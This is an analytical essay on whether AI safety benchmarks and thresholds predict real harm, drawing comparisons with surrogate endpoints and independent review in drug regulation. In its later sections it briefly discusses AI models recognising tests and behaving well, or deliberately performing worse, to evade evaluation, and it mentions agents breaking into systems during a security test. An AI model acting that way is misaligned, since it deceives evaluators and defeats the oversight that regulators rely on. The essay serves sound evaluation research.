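The timing of the May 2025 change is more suspicious. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first applied the safeguards to a model. Its reasoning may be sound, because a few dishonest employees could be a smaller danger than thousands of users who get around the safeguards. But an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion if its security had already met the old standard.

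Anthropic made the February 2026 change before its models reached the levels in question. It said it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that the company wouldn't follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

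Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research, but other obstacles halve it, so overall progress stays the same. Under the new July 2026 wording, the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been difficult to define.

Some thresholds can shift without any edit to the document. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Vague thresholds also leave room for interpretation. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards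 anyway, but a less cautious company could have waited for clearer results.

Developers sometimes report that a model may have reached a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion only the night before.

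### Which routes need the company's help?

Choosing a metric because it makes a chatbot look safer requires someone who knows the scores and has a stake in the result. If a regulator chose without seeing any scores, its metric would be as likely to understate a particular chatbot's safety as to overstate it. The chatbots that passed would still tend to be less safe than they looked, because those with favourable errors pass more often, but no developer could improve its chances by choosing a favourable metric. A company can also move a threshold much more easily if it writes or negotiates the threshold itself. A regulator might raise its own threshold under pressure, but the company would first have to persuade it.

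As with the EU's laboratory test for cars, a developer can train towards any test it can see or predict, even one the regulator wrote alone. Tests also become outdated no matter who wrote them, and a regulator working alone might notice leaked answers or faulty questions later than the developers would. It could also leave out a harm because the harm was hard to count or nobody had thought of it, though a company may have a reason to keep it off the list.

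Excluding developers from the choice of metric would therefore help most against flattering metrics and moving thresholds. To stop developers from training towards the test, a regulator would have to keep the questions secret and replace them often.

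## Do AI test results predict harm in the world?

To learn whether chatbots with higher test scores injure fewer people, someone has to measure both the scores and the outcomes. A regulator can't learn this just by keeping its test questions secret and replacing them every month. Few studies of AI have measured both, and most of those count intermediate outcomes, such as completed laboratory tasks, rather than injuries. Test scores have usually made AI look more helpful, and therefore sometimes more dangerous, than it was when people used it, but there are exceptions.

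### Novices in a biology laboratory

In early 2025, AI models began to beat biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Biosecurity researchers worried that such a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks, and the staff assessing their results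 did not know who had used AI. The main measure was whether participants completed three tasks that stood in for the core steps of making a virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed all three. Experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected 27% and 12%.

So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group did get further on most of the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped novices a little, but probably did not make them five times as likely to succeed. A determined attacker might get more help from a model than these volunteers did, since 40%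 of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The result suited the Forum's members, but the researchers registered the main endpoint in advance and gave the funders no authority over the design. They did lower the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before they knew which group each sample came from.

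Similar models made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The two studies used different people and tasks, so physical work may not explain all of the difference in results. The difference still suggests that a model's answers about laboratory work are a poor guide to what a novice can do with them.

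Completing the laboratory tasks is itself a proxy for an outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. No data exist to check that estimate, and forecasters had just greatly overestimated how many novices would finish the tasks.

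### Patients and clinicians

The closest study to the medical advice chatbot is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of invented patients and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three AI models, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

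When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. They did worse than people without the models, and were no better at choosing what to do. A regulator that relied on the 94.9% figure would have greatly overestimated how well the models helped people, though these models are now old and newer ones may be better at drawing information out of people.

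Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, split this gap into parts. Accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when patients' own questions replaced doctors' complete descriptions, and to 64% when the exchange ran over several messages. A better test could reproduce both conditions. The last 30 points, from 64% to 34%, depended on what people did with the answers, which no test of the model alone can measure. Bean and colleagues tried replacing the participants with AI-simulated users, but these did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted real people's results.

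A Kenyan trial came closer to measuring harm directly. It tested an AI tool that read clinicians' notes as they typed and warned them about possible mistakes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool improved the quality of decisions but did not significantly change patient outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

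The surrogate seems to have improved without any benefit to patients, but the trial can't establish that. Failures were so uncommon that, even with 9,691 patients, the trial could have missed a reduction in failures of nearly a fifth by chance. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests because the researchers randomised clusters rather than individual patients.

### Programmers and their benchmarks

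Software offers more data than medicine, though the data measure useful work rather than harm. In early 2025, the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the programming test that OpenAI later abandoned. In a METR trial at about the same time, experienced programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

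METR (2026) then repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took about 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero change.

METR thinks these figures understate AI's benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who did held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One said they avoided listing work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

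Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew that programmers had misjudged this before, gave lower estimates of the value AI added to their work than any other group.

Another way to check a benchmark is to have the people who would use or maintain the passing work review it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written repairs from SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed human repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier, without being told whether a person or a model had written each repair. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human repairs, so METR adjusted the AI results for their strictness. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half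 of the AI repairs that had passed the benchmark.

Some of the rejected repairs were only untidy, but others failed to fix the fault or broke something else, so the benchmark overstated how much of the work was ready to use. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a maintainer's comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of doing better. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that the coding company Cognition has since built, based on whether a maintainer would accept the work.

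SWE-bench Verified could also understate ability, because OpenAI's audit found faulty hidden tests. METR's maintainers found that the tests had wrongly rejected a repair for only one of the 27 problems they checked, but OpenAI had concentrated on problems that its model kept failing. OpenAI says such faults arose because programmers had written the tests to check one particular repair.

An understatement is more worrying when the test measures a dangerous ability. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe two versions of a virology test. On the version that required one correct answer per question, o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%. On a harder version that required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A regulator that saw only the first result would have concluded that o3 was no more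 capable than o1.

### What safety benchmarks count

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. On such a test, a chatbot that fails 10 of 500 prompts scores 98% whether it was rude ten times or recommended a lethal dose ten times. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels chosen.

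The review also found that 81% of the benchmarks covered only risks their designers had specified in advance, and 68% tested single messages rather than conversations. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative. Even if the true figures were ten points lower, most of the benchmarks would still resemble the regulator's test of 500 single prompts.

A pass rate also leaves out how often users make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

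estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones, so it failed to refuse hateful prompts about twice as often. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests were gives about 11 unrefused self-harm requests and 69 unrefused hateful ones per million requests of all kinds, a sixfold difference.

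Harm also depends on how many people use a model. In scenarios about teenagers who had injured themselves in suicide attempts, one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model gave inadequate replies equally often (12.5%). Yu and colleagues estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. They had to assume how often teenagers ask for such help, and they did not observe any injuries. The calculation is still more useful to a regulator than the identical failure rates alone, because it shows which data are still needed.

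### What a clean result can establish

Suppose a chatbot answers 520 dangerous prompts without producing anything harmful. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is:

(1 − p)⁵²⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.57%. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same limit. If users ask 200,000 such questions a week, a rate just below that limit would still mean more than 1,100 harmful answers.

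How reassuring a clean test result is depends on how often an unsafe model would cause the harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the chance that an unsafe model would pass 520 trials by luck, and how many clean trials would reduce that chance to 5%.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result in 520 trials | Trials needed to cut that chance to 5% |
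|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | about 300,000 |

A modest test gives strong evidence about common harms but weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose a regulator thinks a chatbot is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1% or 0.5%. After 520 trials without harm, the odds are about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result moves the odds to only 1.3 to 1. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the practical limit, which is too few to verify a harm rate of one in 100,000.

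Comparing two models takes even more trials than setting a limit for one. If an update cut the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a comparison with 520 prompts per model would have only a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement. Kaur estimates that raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

These calculations are optimistic because they assume independent trials. Test writers often produce many versions of one prompt, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the 520 prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they carry roughly as much information as 520 ÷ 1.9 = 274 independent prompts. The limit of 0.57% also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular benchmarks were quite unlike ordinary users' messages. They might resemble real attackers' messages,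 but no large public collection of those exists.

For a rare harm, a better attack provides stronger evidence than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a skilled tester could get dangerous instructions out of 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptably safe ones. One failed attempt would then favour safety by 9 to 1, which is stronger evidence than 520 prompts without a harmful response provide against a harm rate of 0.1%. But testers have to establish those percentages by trying the attack on models whose abilities are already known, and Kaur found that developers almost never report such figures. An attempt counts as one trial even if the tester sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to the earlier ones.

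### Where the comparison with medicine weakens

CAST could expose two dangerous drugs with about 1,500 patients because death was common among them. Nobody can run such a trial for an engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid, and an AI model may never have helped cause either. A regulator has no series of outcomes to compare with the test scores, so it can't calculate trial-level surrogacy for these harms. It has to rely on intermediate steps, such as whether novices complete laboratory tasks, and on expert judgement about the rest.

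Control groups are also harder to find. Researchers can't randomly choose which bank a criminal with an AI model will attack, the way they can choose which clinicians use an AI tool. Where a trial is possible, people may refuse to join the control group, as METR's programmers did. Delaying a trial makes refusal more likely, because people become less willing to give up AI the longer they have used it.

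New AI models can come out while researchers are still testing older ones, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trial. According to METR, four new leading models came out during Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, and companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. In METR's article, a researcher who worked on the trial proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests still predict anything. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks, so money is not the main obstacle. But the proposal works only if companies can tighten a model's safeguards after its release, which they can't do once people have downloaded their own copies.

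The most unusual difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. A drug can't do this, although the patients in its trial can. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, all 520 clean answers may result from that detection, and further prompts of the same kind would add almost no evidence. Kaur points out that this also weakens the evidence from a skilled attack that worked on a reference model, since the new model might hide an ability that the reference model revealed.

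AI testers can make identical copies of a model and ask each a different question, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same time. Copying makes it much easier to find out what changes a model's answers, but it doesn't help testers find out what people do with those answers.

### What incident reports could add

Incident reports record harm that has already happened, so they are the most obvious source of hard endpoints. They can also reveal dangers that nobody thought to test. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test, regulators learned something they could not have learned from a refusal rate. If investigators can reproduce an incident, they have proved that the model can cause that kind of harm, no matter how many earlier tests it passed.

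For common injuries, reports could also show whether a metric still predicts harm. If a chatbot's refusal rate rises with each update but confirmed injuries per million conversations do not fall, the regulator has reason to question the metric. Each report would need to name the model version and include the conversation, and the developer would have to supply the total number of conversations.

Even then, a simple count of reported injuries could mislead. Suppose one chatbot has 40 reported injuries in 400 million conversations and another has 10 in 50 million. The second looks twice as dangerous, with 0.2 reports per million conversations compared with 0.1. But if the second chatbot's developer makes reporting easy and hears about half of the injuries, while the first's hears about a tenth, the true rate is 1.0 per million for the first chatbot and 0.4 for the second. A regulator that punished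 companies for high counts would encourage them to make reporting harder.

Reports also can't easily show what would have happened without AI. A man who took the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice might have found the same advice on a website, just as a patient who died on flecainide might have died anyway. Investigators would need a comparison group, or at least a good estimate of how often people who don't use chatbots suffer similar injuries.

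The lack of reported catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. The rule of dividing three by the number of trials also works for years, so ten years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only average rates above 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. That calculation assumes constant risk, but the models in use would change greatly over the decade.

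## What does independent endpoint review achieve in medicine?

Independent endpoint review can mean checking whether an endpoint occurred, such as whether a patient's chest pain was really a heart attack, or judging whether a trial is measuring the right thing. A company can therefore truthfully say that outsiders reviewed its endpoint even if they only re-read patients' scans.

The table shows who does this work. It includes safety monitoring boards, which watch a trial's results for signs of harm.

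| Reviewer | Question | Who appoints and pays | What the reviewers see | Does their view bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event committee or central scan readers | Did this patient have the event? | The trial's sponsor or public funder | Records or scans, normally without the treatment | Usually, since the analysis relies on it |
| Safety monitoring board | Should the trial continue? | The trial's sponsor or public funder | Interim results for each treatment group | No |
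| FDA advisory committee | Whatever the FDA asks | The FDA | The company's and the FDA's analyses | No |
| FDA biomarker qualification staff | Can any sponsor use this measure for a stated purpose? | The FDA | Evidence from whoever proposes the measure | Yes, for that purpose |
| Core outcome panel | What should every trial in a disease report? | Researchers, often with grants | Past trials, and surveys of patients and doctors | No |
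| IQWiG, a German institute | Does a new drug benefit patients more than existing treatment? | Germany's public health insurance system | The company's dossier and published research | No, but it informs a binding decision |

### Did the event happen?

In a large trial, doctors at dozens of hospitals decide whether their own patients have had a stroke. They may apply the definition differently, and a doctor who knows which patients are taking the new drug may be slower to report a stroke in one of them. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes the usual remedy, in which the hospital sends brain scans, notes or video to a central team of experts, whose verdict normally replaces the hospital's in the analysis.

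On average, independent endpoint review changes estimated treatment effects very little. Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, pooled 47 trials with 275,078 patients in which both the hospitals and a committee had judged the same events. They divided the treatment's odds ratio based on the hospitals' judgments by the one based on the committee's, so a figure below 1 means that the hospitals' judgments made the treatment look better. The average was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04). It was also 1.00 in the 35 trials whose hospital assessors did not know which treatment each patient received.

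In the remaining 12 trials, the assessors did know. In two of them, the committee looked for events independently, and the ratio was 0.76. If such a committee put the odds ratio at 0.80, the hospitals would have put it at 0.61, a much larger benefit. In the other ten, the committee only re-examined events that the hospitals had reported, and the ratio was 1.11. Neither figure differs significantly from 1, but they differ significantly from each other. A committee that sees only reported strokes can throw out a false one but can't find one that a doctor failed to report. Its agreement with the hospitals is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

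Committees can also reject real events. They may fail to confirm a genuine hospital admission for heart failure because the paperwork is incomplete. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* found that committees' and hospitals' counts usually gave similar results, but in one trial, PARAGON-HF, the result was borderline by the committee's count and nominally positive by the hospitals' count.

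The problem is harder in cancer trials, because many of them measure how long a tumour takes to grow, and doctors can disagree about a scan. Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials Comparing Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR)*, compared the hospitals' readings with those of central readers who did not know which treatment each patient received. When the hospitals didn't know either, the central readers' hazard ratio was only 1.4% higher, a difference that chance could explain. In open-label trials, where the hospitals did know, it was 6.2% higher. That difference would raise a hazard ratio of 0.70 at the hospitals to about 0.74, which is still a clear benefit.

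Lian and colleagues conclude that central review is often unnecessary. All of them worked for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, which pay for such reviews, although they included every Roche trial with both central and hospital readings, whatever its result. They report that the two readings agreed on statistical significance in 40 of 46 comparisons. But of the 22 comparisons that were significant on the hospitals' readings, five were not significant under central review. Some of those five may have been so close to the threshold that a tiny change would alter the result, but a regulator would still want to know about them.

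Independent researchers found a gap of about the same size. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the effect on tumour growth or death looked about 5% better in hospitals' readings than in central readers', and found no exaggeration in the share of tumours that shrank. However, of the 149 reports that described both kinds of reading for tumour growth, only 92 gave both results. If companies tend to leave out the less flattering result, the true gap is larger.

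Errors in judging whether tumours have shrunk matter more in a trial without a control group. If a doctor overestimates shrinkage in both groups of a randomised trial, the comparison may remain roughly accurate, but in a single-group trial nothing offsets the error. Dello Russo and Navarra (2022), in *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*, found significant overestimation in single-group trials, which sometimes support accelerated approval.

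Sponsors don't always use central review where it would help most. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* examined 237 phase III trials whose main endpoint was the time until the cancer grew or the patient died. It reported that 60 of them (25%) had neither a double-blind design nor blinded central review.

### What re-reading the heartbeats would have missed

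Suppose Bristol-Myers had hired a committee to re-read every heart recording from its encainide trials without knowing who had taken the drug. The committee would have correctly confirmed that encainide suppressed extra beats. But that was the wrong endpoint, so even a perfect review would have made the case for approval look stronger without saving anyone.

CAST, a trial that counted deaths, revealed the drugs' harm. An independent safety monitoring board oversaw it. Such a board usually consists of a few doctors and at least one statistician who have no other part in the trial. They periodically review the results for each treatment group and can recommend stopping the trial if one group is doing much worse. The doctors treating the patients don't see these results, so early results can't influence how they treat or recruit patients.

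CAST's board advised a public institute that had no drug to sell. In a company's trial, the company normally appoints and pays the board, and relies on conflict-of-interest rules to keep it independent. The company also makes the final decision, though ignoring a warning about deaths would be very risky.

A board can find only what its trial can reveal, so a board monitoring the two-week encainide trial could not have found the danger.

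### Committees that advise the FDA

An advisory committee can challenge an endpoint, as the panel on ANCHOR did when it doubted that lower triglycerides would help patients. But the FDA writes the questions, and it never asked the aducanumab panel to vote on amyloid as a surrogate. In September 2026 a panel backed Galleri, a blood test for many kinds of cancer, but asked that claims about "early" detection be removed. The FDA had said it would not consider clinical benefit in its decision, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026). The vote therefore did not address whether the test helps people live longer.

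The FDA usually does what its advisory committees recommend. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found that the agency's actions matched 262 of 298 votes (88%) between 2010 and 2021. The FDA eventually approved 97% of the new drugs that a committee supported. One year after the vote, it had declined 88% of the new drugs that a committee opposed, but this share fell to 67% as it approved more of them. Many of these later approvals may have rested on new evidence, but the FDA seldom asked the committee to review it.

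Agreement doesn't prove influence either. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may simply predict what the FDA was going to do, or that the agency may arrange a meeting to favour the answer it wants. It could do this by adding temporary members to a committee. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that temporary members made up half of the voters at 88 meetings. Their majority view matched the FDA's action in 87.5% of meetings, compared with 80.7% for permanent members. Chance could explain the difference, so it is not good evidence that the FDA packs its panels.

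Industry also has some links to the members. Millman reports that nearly 40% of almost 240 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022 included a patient or consumer representative with active ties to an advocacy group funded by drug companies. In 11% of meetings, the company whose product was under review had given money to such a group. The representatives often didn't disclose these ties. The study did not test whether the ties affected votes, and each meeting had on average only one patient and one consumer representative.

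The most useful meetings for choosing endpoints may be those where advisers discuss matters such as trial design without voting on a product. Daval and colleagues counted 14 meetings without a regulatory vote in 2011 and one in 2021. In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, proposed returning to this kind of work. According to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, he wanted committees to stop voting on individual drugs and study general questions, such as which endpoint suits Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.

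Half of that idea was good, because committees that review finished trials meet too late to choose the endpoint. But critics replied that public meetings on particular drugs raise questions that neither the company nor the FDA has considered. Tidmarsh resigned that November, and the main change that followed was fewer meetings. Lawrence (2026), in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, counted 14 across the agency in 2025, down from 38 in 2024. Three officials also told her that the White House now had to approve new members, a job career staff used to handle, so a committee free of company money could still lack independence.

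Drug meetings resumed in April 2026 after a nine-month gap, and in September the FDA began recruiting new members.

### How well supported are the accepted surrogates?

Since 2018 the FDA has published a table of the surrogate endpoints it accepts, and it updates the table every six months. The table covers more than 100 combinations of disease, use and patient group, according to *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022), a paper by FDA staff. Companies can use it to see what has worked before, but a surrogate can be listed without anyone having compared it with hard endpoints across many trials.

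In *Associations between surrogate markers and clinical outcomes for non-oncologic chronic disease treatments* (2024), Joshua Wallach and colleagues looked for such comparisons for 37 of the table's surrogates, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 surrogates (59%), they found no analysis that pooled trials to test the link between the surrogate and clinical outcomes. The other 15 had at least one, but few of these analyses provided strong evidence.

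A missing analysis doesn't show that a surrogate is bad. Some diseases may have had too few trials to pool, and the FDA may hold unpublished company data. But the agency also seems to have relaxed its stated requirements. Officials used to say that surrogates for ordinary approval usually rested, at a minimum, on pooled trials. More recently, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, they have described a range of evidence that includes the biology of the disease, and biology was also a large part of the case for suppressing extra heartbeats.

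### Settling an endpoint before a drug depends on it

Agreeing in advance on the endpoints for a whole disease can keep a sponsor from choosing a flattering one. Researchers do this with core outcome sets, short public lists of what every trial in a disease should measure. Patients, doctors and researchers typically vote on the candidates over several rounds. In rheumatoid arthritis, for example, the list includes pain, swollen joints and how well patients can move. A sponsor can still measure other things, but readers will notice if it leaves out pain. The vote establishes which outcomes people care about, but not whether a blood test predicts those outcomes.

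The FDA's biomarker qualification programme is meant to supply that evidence. A group proposes a measure in a letter, submits a plan for testing it, and then submits the full results. If the FDA qualifies the measure, any company can use it for the stated purpose without negotiating privately with the agency. But *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found that the programme has been very slow. By July 2025 the FDA had accepted 61 projects and qualified eight measures, none of them a surrogate endpoint. Groups proposing surrogates took a median of almost four years just to write the plan.

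On 19 December 2025, the FDA qualified its first surrogate endpoint, the change in hip bone density over two years, for trials in women with postmenopausal osteoporosis. The choice is striking because sodium fluoride had made bones denser but more brittle. According to IFP, a US policy institute, the academics behind the project pooled data on more than 150,000 people from 50 randomised trials. For spine fractures and for other fractures, at least one measure of bone density had a trial-level R² above 0.65. IFP argues that fluoride was an exception because it changed the bone's chemistry, and that animal tests would now catch such a drug.

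The project took 12 years, although doctors had measured bone density for decades and the trials were already finished. Much of that time was spent getting data from the companies that owned it. The project cost about $2 million, mostly paid by companies, while a single trial that counts fractures can cost more than $500 million. No one company had much reason to pay, since its rivals would benefit equally. The private route was still quicker, because in July 2025 the FDA allowed one company to use bone density in its main trial before it had ruled on the project.

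Even a well-supported surrogate endpoint makes trials smaller, and smaller trials can miss harms. IFP expects trials with 500 to 1,000 patients instead of 10,000 or more. Merck tested its osteoporosis drug odanacatib on more than 16,000 women. The drug met its efficacy endpoints, but Merck abandoned it because it raised the risk of stroke. A trial of 1,000 women would probably have missed the stroke risk.

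### When the payer judges the surrogate

Germany adds a check after a drug is on the market. The G-BA, a joint committee of insurers, doctors and hospitals, decides whether the drug has an added benefit over existing treatment. Its decision affects the drug's price. The institute IQWiG usually assesses the evidence first. By law, benefit means longer life, less illness or better quality of life, and the G-BA considers surrogate endpoints only when data on these outcomes are unavailable, as *Requirements for benefit assessment in Germany and England* explains.

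*Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value* sets out IQWiG's numerical rule for surrogates. A surrogate passes if reliable studies put the lower bound of the confidence interval for the trial-level correlation, r, above 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72). It fails if the upper bound is below 0.7 (an R² of 0.49). Tumour disappearance in breast cancer, with its R² of 0.03, would almost certainly fail.

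Between those limits, a drug can still succeed if its effect on the surrogate is large enough. Suppose past trials imply that a drug must cut the rate of cancer growth or death by 40% before anyone can confidently predict longer survival. A 25% cut wouldn't be enough, because the cut would have to be clearly larger than 40%. The limits are somewhat arbitrary, but a company can read them before it designs its trial, and it can't negotiate them for one drug.

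If a surrogate fails, the company may present the results, but the G-BA does not count them as proof of added benefit, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*. The drug can still be sold, but the G-BA's rule gives companies a financial reason to measure hard endpoints even when the regulator doesn't require them. Medicare's restriction on aducanumab worked similarly, though it was a decision about one class of drugs rather than a standing rule.

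Such strictness can also delay recognition of a good drug. Vascepa turned out to work, but it would have had a weak case in Germany too if judged on triglycerides alone. Few other countries are as strict. *Informed decision‐making* cites a survey of 73 agencies that assess treatments for public health systems. Only 29 had any guidance on surrogates, and only a handful, including those in Britain, Australia and Canada, had detailed criteria for accepting one.

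## What would independent review of AI metrics require?

Medicine spreads its safeguards across several bodies, and many drugs reach patients without going through all of them. An AI regulator could combine the useful safeguards into a single procedure. Developers would supply their models and explain what is feasible, but they would not choose which harm to measure, set the threshold, write the test or score the results.

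| Step | Closest medical practice | Who decides | Developer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm, measure and threshold | Core outcome panels; IQWiG's published limits | A public panel | Gives evidence on feasibility |
| Write and run a held-out test | A trial run by a public funder, such as CAST | A government testing institute | Supplies the model |
| Score the results | Central readers who don't know the treatment | Outside scorers who don't know the model | Can contest a score |
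| Audit models that passed | Confirmatory trials after accelerated approval | The regulator, by lot | Supplies the model and usage records |
| Renew or replace the test | Regular updates to the FDA's table of surrogates | The panel, by a fixed date | Reports flaws it has noticed |
| Withdraw a failed metric | The FDA's power to rescind a special protocol assessment | The regulator, with written reasons | Can appeal |

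### A hacking threshold from start to finish

Suppose a government wants to restrict AI models that could help criminals break into company networks. It appoints a panel of security engineers, statisticians and people who run hospital and utility networks, none of whom own shares in a developer. The panel publicly asks developers how long a test would take and what tools a model needs. An engineer at one developer warns that models do much better when they can retry a failed attack, which the panel might not have known.

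The panel then chooses the measure: the share of 60 simulated networks that a model takes over within 24 hours without human help. If the share is 20% or more, the developer may offer the model only to approved customers. The panel decides this before anyone has run the test, so no developer can propose the measure on which its model happened to do best. This protection is incomplete, because developers run similar tests and can guess how their models would score.

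Here the developer benefits from a low score, whereas in the chatbot example it benefited from a high refusal rate. If the developer ran the test, it could get a low score just by giving the model poor tools. The government institute therefore runs the test, giving the model good tools and switching off its safeguards. The institute also keeps the networks secret and replaces them regularly.

Keeping the test questions secret is difficult if the model stays on the developer's computers, because the developer could record the test as it runs. Moving the model to the institute would create the risk that someone steals it there. Double-blind evaluation, which Google DeepMind piloted in August 2026, might avoid both problems because, in principle, it hides the questions from the developer and the model's inner workings from the tester. It would not stop a model from recognising the test and deliberately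 performing worse.

Scoring also needs judgement, for example when a model obtains an administrator's password but runs out of time before using it. The scorers would not know which model they were grading or how close it was to the threshold. They would read the records of all 60 attempts, including apparent failures, to catch any takeover the institute had missed.

With 60 networks, a score of 20% means 12 takeovers. A model that would succeed 25% of the time in the long run has about a 15% chance of scoring 11 or fewer and escaping the restrictions. If the restrictions started at 8 takeovers, that chance would fall to about 1%, but a model with a true success rate of only 10% would have a 25% chance of being restricted unnecessarily. The panel should choose the threshold, since the choice depends on how much risk the public accepts. A developer that disputes its score could pay for a test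 on 60 more networks, but the institute should combine the two results, because letting the second replace the first would reward developers for trying again.

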